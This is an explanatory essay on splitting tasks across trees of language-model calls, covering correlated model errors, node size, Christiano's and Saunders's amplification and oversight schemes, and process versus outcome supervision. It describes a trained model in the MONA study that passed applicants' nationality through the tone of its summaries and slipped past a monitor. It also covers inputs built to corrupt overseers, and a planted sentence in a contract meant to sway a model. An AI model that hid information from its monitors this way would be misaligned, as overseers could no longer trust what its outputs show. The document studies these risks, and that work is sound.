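Using models from different companies in the three places, instead of copies of one model, reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen at random. Across 349 models on another, it was 42% against 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

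Some of this overlap is expected, because test writers include tempting wrong options, and two careful people would also fall for the same ones. But this doesn't explain why better models overlap more. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Harder questions accounted for little of the trend.

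Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much a panel loses. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, their votes are worth as much as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/φ, or 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict less than one.

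People's errors are correlated too, though the equivalent figure for human annotators was 5.8. The comparison somewhat favours the annotators, because their own majority defined the correct answers.

A panel of models can also do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

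A vote among models cannot produce an answer that none of them gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) defines β as the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Any method of choosing among the models' answers therefore has an accuracy of at most 1 − β. For 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, β was 5.2% on MATH-500 (17 of 330 problems). This figure is rough because the count is small and a mistake in the answer key could also make every model appear wrong.

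Comparing models two at a time isn't enough to determine β. Suppose three models each miss two of four questions, and every pair of models has exactly one miss in common. If the first model misses questions 1 and 2, the second misses 1 and 3, and the third misses 1 and 4, then all three miss question 1. But if the third misses 2 and 3 instead, there is no question that all three miss.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives how far voting can go under one standard picture of correlated errors. Each question has a difficulty that all voters share, each voter adds some luck of its own, and ρ is the weight of the shared part. As the number of voters grows, the error of the majority approaches

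Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

where e is the error of a single voter and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a leaf with e = 1% and ρ = 0.5, the floor is 0.05%, and a tree of 100 such leaves could succeed 95% of the time. With ρ = 0.78, the average Chen measured on MATH-500, the floor is 0.42% and the tree succeeds at most 66% of the time.

A modest change in ρ can thus determine whether voting makes the tree reliable, and few people who build a tree will have measured ρ for its questions. Even the lower figure may be optimistic, because Chen's ρ comes from different models and copies of a single model probably share more errors. The same account of errors also predicted that all 67 models would fail together only about 2% of the time.

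Choosing models that differ from one another reduces errors slightly. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how different two models are by compressing their answers to the same open-ended prompts together, because answers with a similar structure then take up less space. Groups of five models chosen to differ by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of equally accurate models.

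Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why the gain is small. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is r, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two nodes have error rates of 10% and 5%, the chance that both are wrong is 0.5% if their errors are independent and can be as high as 5% if they aren't. If two leaves are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong about 0.5% of the time.

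Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading their judgements from internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly when the judgements were read another way. The models' individual error rates mattered more than whether the models were related, so replacing one of two related models with a less accurate, unrelated one can easily do harm. The same formula applies when one model checks another's work.

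### Right parts, wrong whole

Voting on answers at the leaves does not correct errors in the nodes that combine them. One measure of such errors is the compositionality gap, a term Press and colleagues introduced in 2022. Among the questions whose parts a model answers correctly, it is the share that the model still gets wrong as a whole. They found a gap of about 40% for the GPT-3 models, with little improvement as the models grew.

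In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) repeated the test on later models. One task is to give the year of birth of a book's author, such as the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*. A model may correctly answer that John Boyne wrote the book and, when asked separately, that he was born in 1971, but still give the wrong year when asked in one step. Averaged over four tasks, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a model of similar age that reasons before it answers.

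Recomposing answers in a tree is much easier than these tests, because the node can read the intermediate fact from the subanswers instead of having to recall it. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables with all the facts it needed. When the prompt repeated the tables and the question, the model chained three lookups without a mistake and chained four correctly more than 75% of the time, with no written reasoning. Recomposition that only requires using one subanswer to look up another is probably no longer a serious source of error.

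Other kinds of recomposition are harder. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tested models that answer scientific questions by searching for evidence over several rounds. For 87% of the wrong answers, the model had found the evidence for the right answer in at least one round. Some of these answers were wrong only because they were too vague, so not all of them were failures of reasoning.

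*Rethinking Decomposition* (Liao, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models turn questions about a database of American bridges into SQL, a language for querying databases. In the split version, separate model calls wrote subquestions, a query for each, and a final query that combined them. Human reviewers found the 258 subquestions they checked generally valid. But GPT-4o got 90% of the questions right when it wrote the query in one step, and 85% or 86% with splitting, which also more than doubled the time. The difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant, but there was no sign that splitting helped. Liao and colleagues suspect the problem lies in the later stages.

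Correct queries can combine into a wrong one. Suppose someone asks for the oldest bridge in poor condition in each state. One query correctly finds the oldest bridge in each state, and another correctly finds all bridges in poor condition. A node that keeps only the bridges on both lists will leave out every state whose oldest bridge is in good repair.

Errors can also come from how a model splits the question. In a case from *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), the task was to find the mother of Hugh Montgomerie's father. A strong model asked who the father was and then who that man's mother was, and got the right answer. A weaker model asked for Hugh's mother, Anne Livingstone, and then for her parents. The small model at the leaves answered every question correctly, but the tree returned the wrong grandmother. Comparing three independent copies at each leaf would not have caught the error,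 because they would have agreed on every step.

### Can readable parts make a readable whole?

Someone who reads every node of a tree may also fail to understand the tree. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that interpretable pieces do not necessarily make an interpretable whole, using his own knowledge as an example. He understands how transistors work, how to wire them into a processor, how to write a compiler for it, and how to program and train a neural network that runs on it. He therefore understands every piece of a trained network and how the pieces connect, but not what goes on inside the network.

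Wentworth thought the same holds for good behaviour. A person could watch every logic gate in a computer and see none do anything suspicious, but this would do almost nothing to stop a malicious program. He allowed an exception for workers capable enough to foresee what the whole organisation will do, because each can then choose actions that keep its behaviour good. But decomposition trees rely on workers who see only a small piece of the task, and as the number of pieces grows, more of the difficulty lies in how they fit together.

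Ivan Vendrov replied that no supporter of factored cognition would dispute this. They claim that people can choose to combine interpretable pieces in an interpretable way, as people already do in chip factories with billions of components and in the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code. He saw the remaining work as more engineering than research. He worried that an equally powerful system that nobody can interpret might be much easier to build.

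Another commenter doubted that anyone understands such systems well enough for the purpose. People can describe a large organisation in general terms, but they can also say in general terms that a neural network learns, and neither description lets them guarantee much about what the system will do.

Wentworth shows only that readable nodes aren't sufficient, so Vendrov can still argue that good design can supply the rest. Whether good design is enough depends on what passes between the nodes. Engineers can build on a component without studying its insides because they know what it accepts and returns, and have tested it. The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a tree of such components. Each of its 29,500 intermediate theorems has an exact statement, so an agent can use one without knowing how another agent proved it.

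Most decomposition trees pass ordinary language between their nodes, which Wentworth considered obviously unreliable. He noted that people rarely disagree about what the word "tree" means, but clients constantly fail to tell a seller what they want. A model node also has no tested guarantee for its next question.

Errors that all the nodes share can distort the total even when they are too small to notice in any one node. Suppose a tree estimates the cost of a tram line by adding up 100 items of equal cost. If each estimate is off by about 10% in a random direction, most of the errors cancel, and the total is off by about 1%. If the model underestimates every item by 10%, the total is 10% too low. Each estimate looks reasonable on its own, so a reviewer would notice the error only by comparing the total with the cost of finished tram lines.

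## How large a node should be

A single node could estimate the cost of the whole tram line, which would avoid adding up 100 estimates that are all slightly too low. That node could compare the line with finished ones, but a reader couldn't see what its estimate consists of. Anyone who builds a tree has to decide how finely to split the work, and that decision involves separate limits on how much a node takes in, computes and returns.

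A node can be small by one of these measures and large by another. Suppose a node reads a construction company's 60-page offer and answers whether the price includes moving the water pipes. Its input is long, its output is one word, and it may need little computation if the offer has a chapter on pipes. Finding the two primes whose product is a given 60-digit number takes a lot of computation, though the question and the answer each fit on a line. A node that lists every bus stop in a city from memory reads one sentence, does little work per line and returns many pages.

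Tighter limits on a node's input and computation make a tree easier to inspect, because they keep out material that could influence the node's answer and leave less room for reasoning that nobody can read. A tighter limit on the answer's length makes inspection harder, because the reader sees less of the work behind the answer.

### Short questions as a defence

Christiano's plan to protect workers from harmful arguments by keeping their inputs small is part of what he calls security amplification, which means building a group that is harder to corrupt than any of its members. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest input that corrupts a single worker, again measured by how unlikely a person would be to make it up, and k₀ the complexity at which the group stops splitting questions. If k₀ is lower than k_A, the argument goes as follows:

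1. The questions that the group no longer splits are all simpler than k_A, so they are safe.
2. The group splits every more complex question until all the pieces are simpler than k_A.
3. No worker therefore sees a corrupting input, even if the original question contained one.

Corrupting the group then takes a more complex input than corrupting one worker, and a group of such groups would be even harder to corrupt.

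Christiano illustrated this with a worker who fails when reading the phrase "not playing solitaire". In his scheme, no single worker reads the phrase. One worker receives a message such as "the sentence with the list of words [x]", where [x] stands for material that other workers hold. That worker can ask questions about [x] without looking at it. An attacker would have to get the workers to produce the phrase themselves, which is probably much harder. Christiano later added that this method can't work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

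The argument also requires that a group of well-meaning workers behaves well as a whole. Christiano and Saunders both gave an example where it might not. A worker splits the question of what to do into "What does the user want?" and "What action is best according to those values?" Both subquestions look harmless, but answering them produces an action that is optimal for an approximate picture of the user, without anyone asking whether the user would object to it.

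Some judgements can't be split. A person may have an answer within twenty seconds but be unable to give reasons for it, and an attacker could build a question around such a judgement. Christiano suggested asking for the same judgement in many variants, looking for reasons why it might be unreliable in this case, and treating it as one piece of evidence among others. Asking a model node in many variants is easy and can expose an answer that depends on the wording, but not a bias that affects every variant.

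### Two kinds of overseer

Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes two conceptions of the worker that people had been confusing. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who receives a request in ordinary language, has between fifteen minutes and a day, and reads as much of the material as time allows. This person mainly needs to try to be helpful. A low-bandwidth overseer may process only inputs from a fixed, finite set. This restriction covers both the question and the replies from subquestions, though the overseer may pass material on without looking at it.

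High-bandwidth oversight is easier to imagine, and people could try some version of it today. The workers bring common sense about what people want, and their solutions are less likely to contain strange surprises. But a corrupted worker can corrupt others, and a larger group is more likely to have a worker who gets corrupted.

Low-bandwidth oversight is meant to prevent this, but people must first work out how to split tasks into tiny pieces, what exactly corrigibility is, and how to handle philosophical questions. These are hard problems, and no worker sees enough to apply good sense to them. Saunders warned against crediting one scheme with the advantages of both versions. Someone might find iterated amplification plausible while picturing a high-bandwidth overseer, then feel reassured by Christiano's optimism, which was mainly about the low-bandwidth version. Working through the difference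 made Saunders more nervous about the whole approach.

How small the set of inputs must be depends on how rare corrupting inputs are. Christiano had in mind a thoughtful researcher who knows about the possible attacks. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries wouldn't include a corrupting one, felt fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, and didn't know where between the two the danger begins. On his measure of complexity, these numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits.

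The lower number is small enough to test. Someone who writes a query every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, so a team of ten produces about 2 million. Christiano guessed that people who deliberately look for dangerous queries would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people who write queries at random. In a year, the team would then find as many dangerous queries as 20 million to 2 billion random queries would contain.

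Saunders translated the range from 10⁸ to 10³⁰ into 10 to 38 words of typical English, 5 to 20 arbitrary lowercase letters, or 6 to 24 pixels of an image with 16 shades of grey. The range allows more words than letters because ordinary text is predictable. The word counts imply only about six likely choices for each new word. "What does a kilometre of tram line cost to build?" has ten words, so a node at the safe end of the range could read that question and nothing else.

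### Replacing the node with a table

If a worker can receive only 10⁸ different inputs, someone could record its response to each in a table and use the table instead of the worker, as in Saunders's Lookup Table picture. People could check every entry before using the table. At 30 seconds per entry, this would take one person about 500 years of full-time work, which a large organisation could do in a year or two.

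Saunders drew a useful test from this. Anyone who doubts that a group of such tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could. A table can't process a sentence as a whole, so it loses the translator's skill. It also can't detect that a letter of complaint is really a request for a refund if the only sign is the letter's overall tone.

A model can fill in the table cheaply. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* lists a price of $1.70 per million output tokens for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from 2025. At that price, answers of 200 tokens to all 10⁸ queries would cost $34,000. Grading the answers would still take people 500 years of work. If they instead graded a random sample of 10,000 entries and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of all entries are wrong. But almost 30,000 entries could still be wrong, and an attacker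 might need only one of them.

Grading is also hard because many entries, such as whether a sentence sounds evasive, have no agreed answer that a grader can look up. A correction to a table stays in place and doesn't change other entries, whereas training a model further on one answer can change its other answers.

The nodes in most current trees read whole pages, so none of this is possible for them. At six choices per word, there are nearly 10⁷⁸ ordinary texts of 100 words, so nobody could even run the model on all of them. People who use larger nodes can only test a sample of inputs and hope that the rest are similar.

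### A million steps, one per call

The best-known experiment with very small nodes is MAKER, the system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or just over a million. In earlier work, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

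MAKER uses a separate model call for every move. The call contains the rules, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the position that results. Calls for the same move continue until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a call gives the right answer with probability p, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

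1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Suppose the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong. With a required lead of k = 2 votes, voting picks a wrong move about one time in a million, and the model solves the whole puzzle only 35% of the time. With k = 3, it solves the puzzle 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer tasks need few extra votes per move.

To show why the nodes should be small, the researchers calculated the cost of giving each call m moves instead of one. Let s be the number of moves in the task and c the cost of generating one move. The total cost is then about

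c·s·k / (pᵐ⁻¹(2p − 1))

The cost grows exponentially with m, the number of moves per call, because two answers count as the same vote only if all their moves match. If p, the chance of getting each move right, is 0.99, making 100 moves per call costs 2.7 times as much as making one, and making 1,000 costs about 23,000 times as much.

This is a strong argument against very large nodes, but a weaker one for nodes of a single move. If p is 0.999, the whole task costs less than 1% more with ten moves per call than with one. The formula also assumes that a call's cost is proportional to its number of moves, but the model has to read the instructions again on every call. Ten moves per call might therefore be cheaper in practice, as long as the model's accuracy per move doesn't drop.

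MAKER solved the puzzle without error, using k = 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. It also discarded any response that ran over 750 tokens or had the wrong format. About 10% of responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones, apparently because a model that has gone wrong tends to keep writing. The nodes were small by all three measures.

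The researchers had supplied the whole strategy, although models often suggest it themselves. Every prompt gave the rule for choosing moves: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise, make the only legal move with another disk, and repeat. The researchers had also fixed in advance what counts as a step. They acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle, and they present the result as a test of execution rather than insight.

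MAKER therefore has more than a million nodes and almost no need for model intuition. The rule determines every move, so anyone can check a move against it. Most questions people care about have no such rule. In a small further experiment, models also proposed how to split the task, and other model calls voted on the proposals. That system multiplied five-digit numbers without error and reached 95% accuracy with six-digit numbers, but multiplication also has a known method.

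Even with the rule in every prompt, one move needed 18 votes. Each peg's list gives the top disk last, but in some of the wrong responses the model read the list from the wrong end and placed disk 13 on a peg whose top disk was 2. The right answer eventually won, but the researchers found no apparent reason why a few positions were so much harder than the rest. This is a problem for Christiano's argument if the worker is a model, because an input can be short and look ordinary to people, and the model may still often fail on it.

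### When one step is too little

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) showed that one-step nodes can fail on a puzzle with far fewer moves. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand in a row with one empty space between the colours, and the player must swap the two groups. With 12 checkers of each colour, the solution takes 168 moves. The prompts again explained the full strategy. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle and how many tokens it used per solution.

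| Method | Solved, 11 per colour | Solved, 12 per colour | Tokens, 12 per colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move per call | 14% | 0% | 0.4 million |
| One move per call, with votes | 76% | 16% | 1.3 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 5.6 million |

Most moves were easy for the model, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. In a typical case, the model should add a red checker to a long row of red checkers but writes the row one checker too short. More votes make such an error more likely. A one-step node also can't recover from an earlier mistake, because it starts from the wrong position and has no record of how that position came about.

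LEAD makes the node larger only where the votes disagree. There, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and LEAD discards plans that contradict the moves already made. The next vote on the disputed move uses the remaining plans. A node that plans ahead still takes in only one position, but it computes and returns much more. With 13 checkers per colour, where one-step nodes failed, this method solved 76% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for a version that didn't look beyond the current move.

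The improvement took many tokens. LEAD used 5.6 million for 168 moves, or about 33,000 per move. Numbering the checkers, like the disks in the Towers of Hanoi, might take fewer, and Pushkin and Abbé suspect it would prevent many of the errors. The hard moves also differed a lot from model to model. Whether a step is small enough thus depends on the notation and the model, so nobody can tell just from how much work the step seems to involve.

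One-step calls still generally did better than longer ones in which the model chose how many moves to make. GPT-5.2 was an exception on the larger puzzles. When it started from an easy position and got its first move right, it tended to keep making correct moves, even ones it would have got wrong in one-step calls.

### The price of a handoff

In both puzzles, the position on the board contains everything the next node needs. Most work has no such complete record, so each handoff between nodes loses something. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh this loss against the errors a model makes when one long conversation keeps growing. They express both as losses of reliability, using the negative logarithm of the probability of success, so that losses at different steps add up. On a long task, the best number of steps per agent is about

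m* = √(2h / (λk))

Here h is the loss from one handoff, k is the number of tokens each step adds to the conversation, and λ is the loss that each additional token causes at every later step. If h quadruples, each agent should do twice as many steps. If longer conversations don't make the model less accurate, λ is zero and splitting the work only adds handoff losses.

To test this, Anchan and Sen had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, keep the running balance of an account. Some transactions referred back to earlier ones by number only, so the model had to remember or look up the amounts. In one version, a single agent handled all the transactions. In the other, a new agent took over after every five and started from a short note from the previous agent. The table shows how often the final balance was exactly right.

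| Transactions | One agent | New agent after every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

With 100 transactions, both versions wrote about 10,000 tokens, but the single agent read 2 million and the split version 0.2 million, because an agent rereads its growing conversation at every step. With 20 transactions, the split version wrote twice as much, mostly in notes. The formula gave 4.8 steps per agent, close to the five the researchers had picked beforehand. Their measurement of the handoff loss was so imprecise that the loss could have been zero. They also tested only one model, and its accuracy fell steeply as the conversation grew, so a stronger model might do better with much larger nodes.

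The best size also depends on what counts as an error. In a separate test, Anchan and Sen placed up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. The model's arithmetic hardly changed, but the share of responses without the required final line rose from 0% to 25.5%. If a person reads the answers, this result gives no reason to make the node smaller, but a program that looks for the final line would fail on about a quarter of them.

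A good split can also matter more than the number of agents. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues, in which GPT-5 had to work out several investors' transactions from long tables of prices. When experts designed the split, with separate agents for each investor, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 96.5%, for about $555 instead of $478. Automatic methods of organising agents gained at most 6.6 points and cost two to five times as much. Splitting a task doesn't help if the model can't do the smaller steps. GPT-4o, an older model, went only from 22.1% to 22.6% with the experts' split.

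### Pages, claims and lemmas

For long documents, the best node size depends on how far apart the relevant passages are. In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) cut texts of 128,000 tokens into pieces, gave each piece to a separate model call and used another call to combine the results. The table shows the scores of Llama 3.1 70B. The tasks use different scales, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

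| Task | 1,000-token pieces | 16,000-token pieces | 64,000-token pieces | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the value stored under a key | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Answer questions about a text | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Summarise a book | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Name a masked speaker in a script | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The model can find a stored value when the text is split into tiny pieces, because only one piece contains it. Finer splitting made the model much worse at naming a masked speaker, which requires knowing how the characters talk to each other throughout the script. Medium-sized pieces worked best for answering questions and summarizing. Overlapping neighbouring pieces by 1,000 tokens didn't reliably help, and with 16,000-token pieces it lowered the question-answering score from 0.63 to 0.54.

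Xu and colleagues attribute the errors to three sources: missed connections between pieces, confusion that grows with the length of a piece, and mistakes in combining the results. Smaller pieces reduce only the second. A good instruction can sometimes preserve a connection. For example, to find the second-smallest number in a long list, each node must return the two smallest numbers in its piece, because both might be smaller than anything in the other pieces. If each returned only its second-smallest, the combining node might not receive the right answer.

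The models in this study date from 2024, so the best sizes have probably changed. But finding a good size takes little work. When Xu and colleagues tried each size on only five documents, they usually found one close to the best.

Research on checking factual claims reaches similar conclusions with much smaller units. The sentence "The tram line opened on time and cost less than planned" makes two claims. A node that checks the whole sentence at once may find evidence for the opening date and mark both claims as supported. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes this as a recurring error. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), whether further splitting helps depends on the length of the text and the strength of the checking model.

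Some researchers therefore train the splitting model to suit the checking model. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that this raised one measure of accuracy by up to 6.24 points. But pieces sized for a particular model may not be the right size for a person who wants to check them.

Choosing where to divide a problem can itself require intuition. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026) describes how a mathematician and an AI agent turned a proof from physics into computer-checked form. The agent could prove a well-specified lemma and split one that was too large. The human chose where to divide the proof, which of several equivalent routes to take and when to give up on one. The paper predicts that agents will improve at this quickly. A few months later, when Anthropic's agents reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one of them divided up the work. In a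 tree without a proof checker, a model that decides where to divide a problem adds another unexplained judgement, which affects every node below.

Finer splitting doesn't always use more tokens. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) observes that Gemini 3 Pro often needed more than 20,000 tokens for a single attempt at a hard competition problem, and sometimes ran out before it finished. Agents could solve many such problems in two to four steps of at most about 4,000 tokens each. The paper presents this as a preliminary observation that isn't expected to hold for every system.

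### One offer, split two ways

Suppose the construction company's offer for the tram line has 30,000 words, or about 40,000 tokens, and the city wants to know how much it will end up paying. In the coarse version, one node reads the whole offer and returns a figure with a paragraph of explanation. With 500 tokens of instructions and 2,000 tokens of output, this takes about 42,500 tokens.

The paragraph might say that the city should expect to pay a fifth more than the offer states, mainly because the price leaves out moving the water pipes. A reader can check whether the offer leaves that out. The estimate of a fifth may draw on what the model learned about dozens of similar projects, or on the way companies phrase offers when they expect to ask for more money later. The reader has no way to check this intuition, though it could be the most valuable part of the answer.

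In the fine version, 400 nodes each read about 75 words and note which costs the passage includes or excludes. Another 45 nodes combine the notes in groups of ten. If each node uses 700 tokens, including the instructions, the tree uses about 310,000 tokens, seven times as many as the single node. With three votes at every node, the tree uses 22 times as many as the single node.

A reader of the fine tree can look up what each passage contributed to the total. But suppose the price on page 4 covers all works in Annex C, and Annex C, on page 51, omits the pipes. Neither passage looks unusual, and no leaf receives both. A combining node could connect them only if the leaves passed on the reference to the annex, which they may not do unless someone thought to instruct them to. A leaf also can't detect from its one passage that the offer becomes vague wherever costs are hard to predict.

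The fine tree gives better protection against the company. A sentence in the offer designed to make a model accept the price could affect everything the single node writes. In the fine tree, it would reach one leaf directly and influence the others only through that leaf's note. Even so, 75 words is about twice the upper end of the range Saunders worked out, where Christiano already felt unsafe.

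A fine tree also takes longer to check. At 30 seconds per node, checking all 445 answers takes 3.7 hours, while someone who reads 250 words a minute can read the offer itself in two hours. The fine tree saves time only if several people share the checking or if checking a sample of the answers is enough.

For this question, chapters are probably a better unit than the whole offer or 75-word passages, provided that each node also receives the annexes its chapter refers to. If the city has kept the offers for a few finished tram lines, it can try several node sizes on them and see which gives estimates closest to what the lines cost.

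## How training changes what a node does

The city could also use its finished tram lines to train the nodes. Suppose one node estimates the cost of the track, another estimates the cost of moving the water pipes, and the tree adds the two. Under outcome supervision, both nodes receive a reward when the total is close to what the line cost. Under process supervision, someone grades each node on its own estimate, so the track node receives a reward only if it estimates the cost of the track well.

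Say the track cost 60 million and the pipes 20 million, but the nodes answer 60 and 10. If a is the track estimate and b the pipe estimate, outcome supervision reduces the squared error of the total:

(a + b − 80)²

Raising a reduces this error as much as raising b, so training raises both by the same amount and stops at 65 and 15. The total is now right, but the track estimate, which was already right, is now 5 million too high. Process supervision instead reduces (a − 60)² + (b − 20)², which leaves a unchanged and raises b to 20. But this requires someone who knows what the pipes cost, whereas outcome supervision needs only the final bill.

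Training on many lines helps if track and pipe costs vary independently, because only correct estimates of both will fit every total. But this works only while the tree just adds the answers. If training also changes the node that combines them, the track node can report twice the real cost and the combining node can halve it. Every total is then correct, but anyone else who reads the track estimate gets a wrong figure still labeled "cost of track".

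### Parts that keep their labels

Stuhlmüller and Byun described this problem in 2022, in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. If developers start with a meaningful decomposition and then train all of it for one overall score, the score improves, but soon nobody can interpret the components in isolation. One of their examples is MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level without using human games. It has three parts. The first turns what the program observes into an internal state, the second predicts the next state from the current state and a move, and the third estimates how good a state is and which moves to consider.

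MuZero's developers trained all three parts together, to earn rewards and to be consistent with each other. Although the second part looks like a model of the game, its states only have to be useful to the other parts and need not correspond to anything a chess player would recognise.

Model nodes exchange ordinary language, which has a meaning that training could change, whereas the lists of numbers that MuZero's parts exchange had no meaning before training. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on a task that amounts to a two-node tree with context isolation. In the first step, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality. In the second, it sees only the rewritten text and accepts or rejects the application. Another model reads the rewritten text and penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers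 generated the applications so that the applicant's nationality predicted the right decision every time, but cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

The researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, and let the reward for the decision influence the rewriting step too. After training, the model scored higher than it could have without information about nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The rewritten text conveyed the nationality through its tone. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application called her Welsh, which the data favoured, the summary described her as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. The summary of an otherwise identical application that called her English included a warning that she had very little disposable income. When the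 researchers changed the nationalities in the applications but kept the correct decisions the same, the model's score fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality.

Someone who inspected the first node would still find a readable summary that follows the node's instructions, but the summary now also conveys what the second node should decide.

The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still conveyed nationality only through tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

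### The case for judging steps

Ought gives two main reasons to supervise the process. First, many important questions have no result to train on. If a city asks how a tram line will affect its traffic in thirty years, nobody can grade the answer until then, but people can judge today whether each step makes sense. Second, a measured result is usually a proxy for what people want, and a capable enough system will find ways to improve the measurement without improving anything else. People already trust some things because of how they were made. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, although nobody had launched one before, because it consisted of well-understood modules and followed a well-understood plan.

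Most systems fall somewhere in between. Ought mentions WebGPT, which answers questions by searching the web. It learned what to search for from ratings of its final answers instead of by imitating human searches. In a tree with a search node trained this way, most nodes could keep their original jobs while the search node learns whatever queries lead to well-rated answers.

Performance is the main argument against process supervision. Ought grants that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system by any single measure. In image recognition and language processing, end-to-end systems replaced more structured ones, which now do much worse on standard tests. Ought nevertheless hoped that process-based systems might protect themselves by rejecting any change that blurs a component's role. One reader asked why anyone running such a system would keep that rule, given the pressure to improve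 the final score. The reader thought modular systems were more likely to survive for economic reasons, because developers can train a general component once and reuse it in many products.

Another reader doubted that complicated processes are easier to understand. People may predict a system's failures better by knowing which result it was trained for, and under what conditions, than by studying thousands of lines of code. For example, if a tree learned to estimate costs from tram lines in flat cities, one can guess without reading its nodes that it will do badly in a hilly city. But this requires knowing which differences matter. A loan officer who knew only that the two-step system had learned to make accurate decisions would have been unlikely to guess how it did so.

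Ought notes that any neural network is outcome-based to some extent, because training keeps whatever internal computation makes the whole network work well. If someone grades only a node's answer, the tree has process supervision, but the model inside the node still has outcome supervision. Ought therefore wants to limit how much computation happens out of sight, and smaller nodes would help. But even a small node can learn to produce well-graded answers through computation that no one has seen.

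### What the comparisons found

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback*, ran the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task, school mathematics problems. The two led to similar rates of wrong final answers, and outcome supervision needed fewer human labels. Getting correct steps as well required process supervision or a learned grader that imitated it. In the best earlier results, 14.0% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained faulty reasoning. Their best result reduced this to 3.4%, while wrong final answers fell only from 16.8% to 12.7%. The models are long out of date, but later experiments have found the same difference between answers and reasoning.

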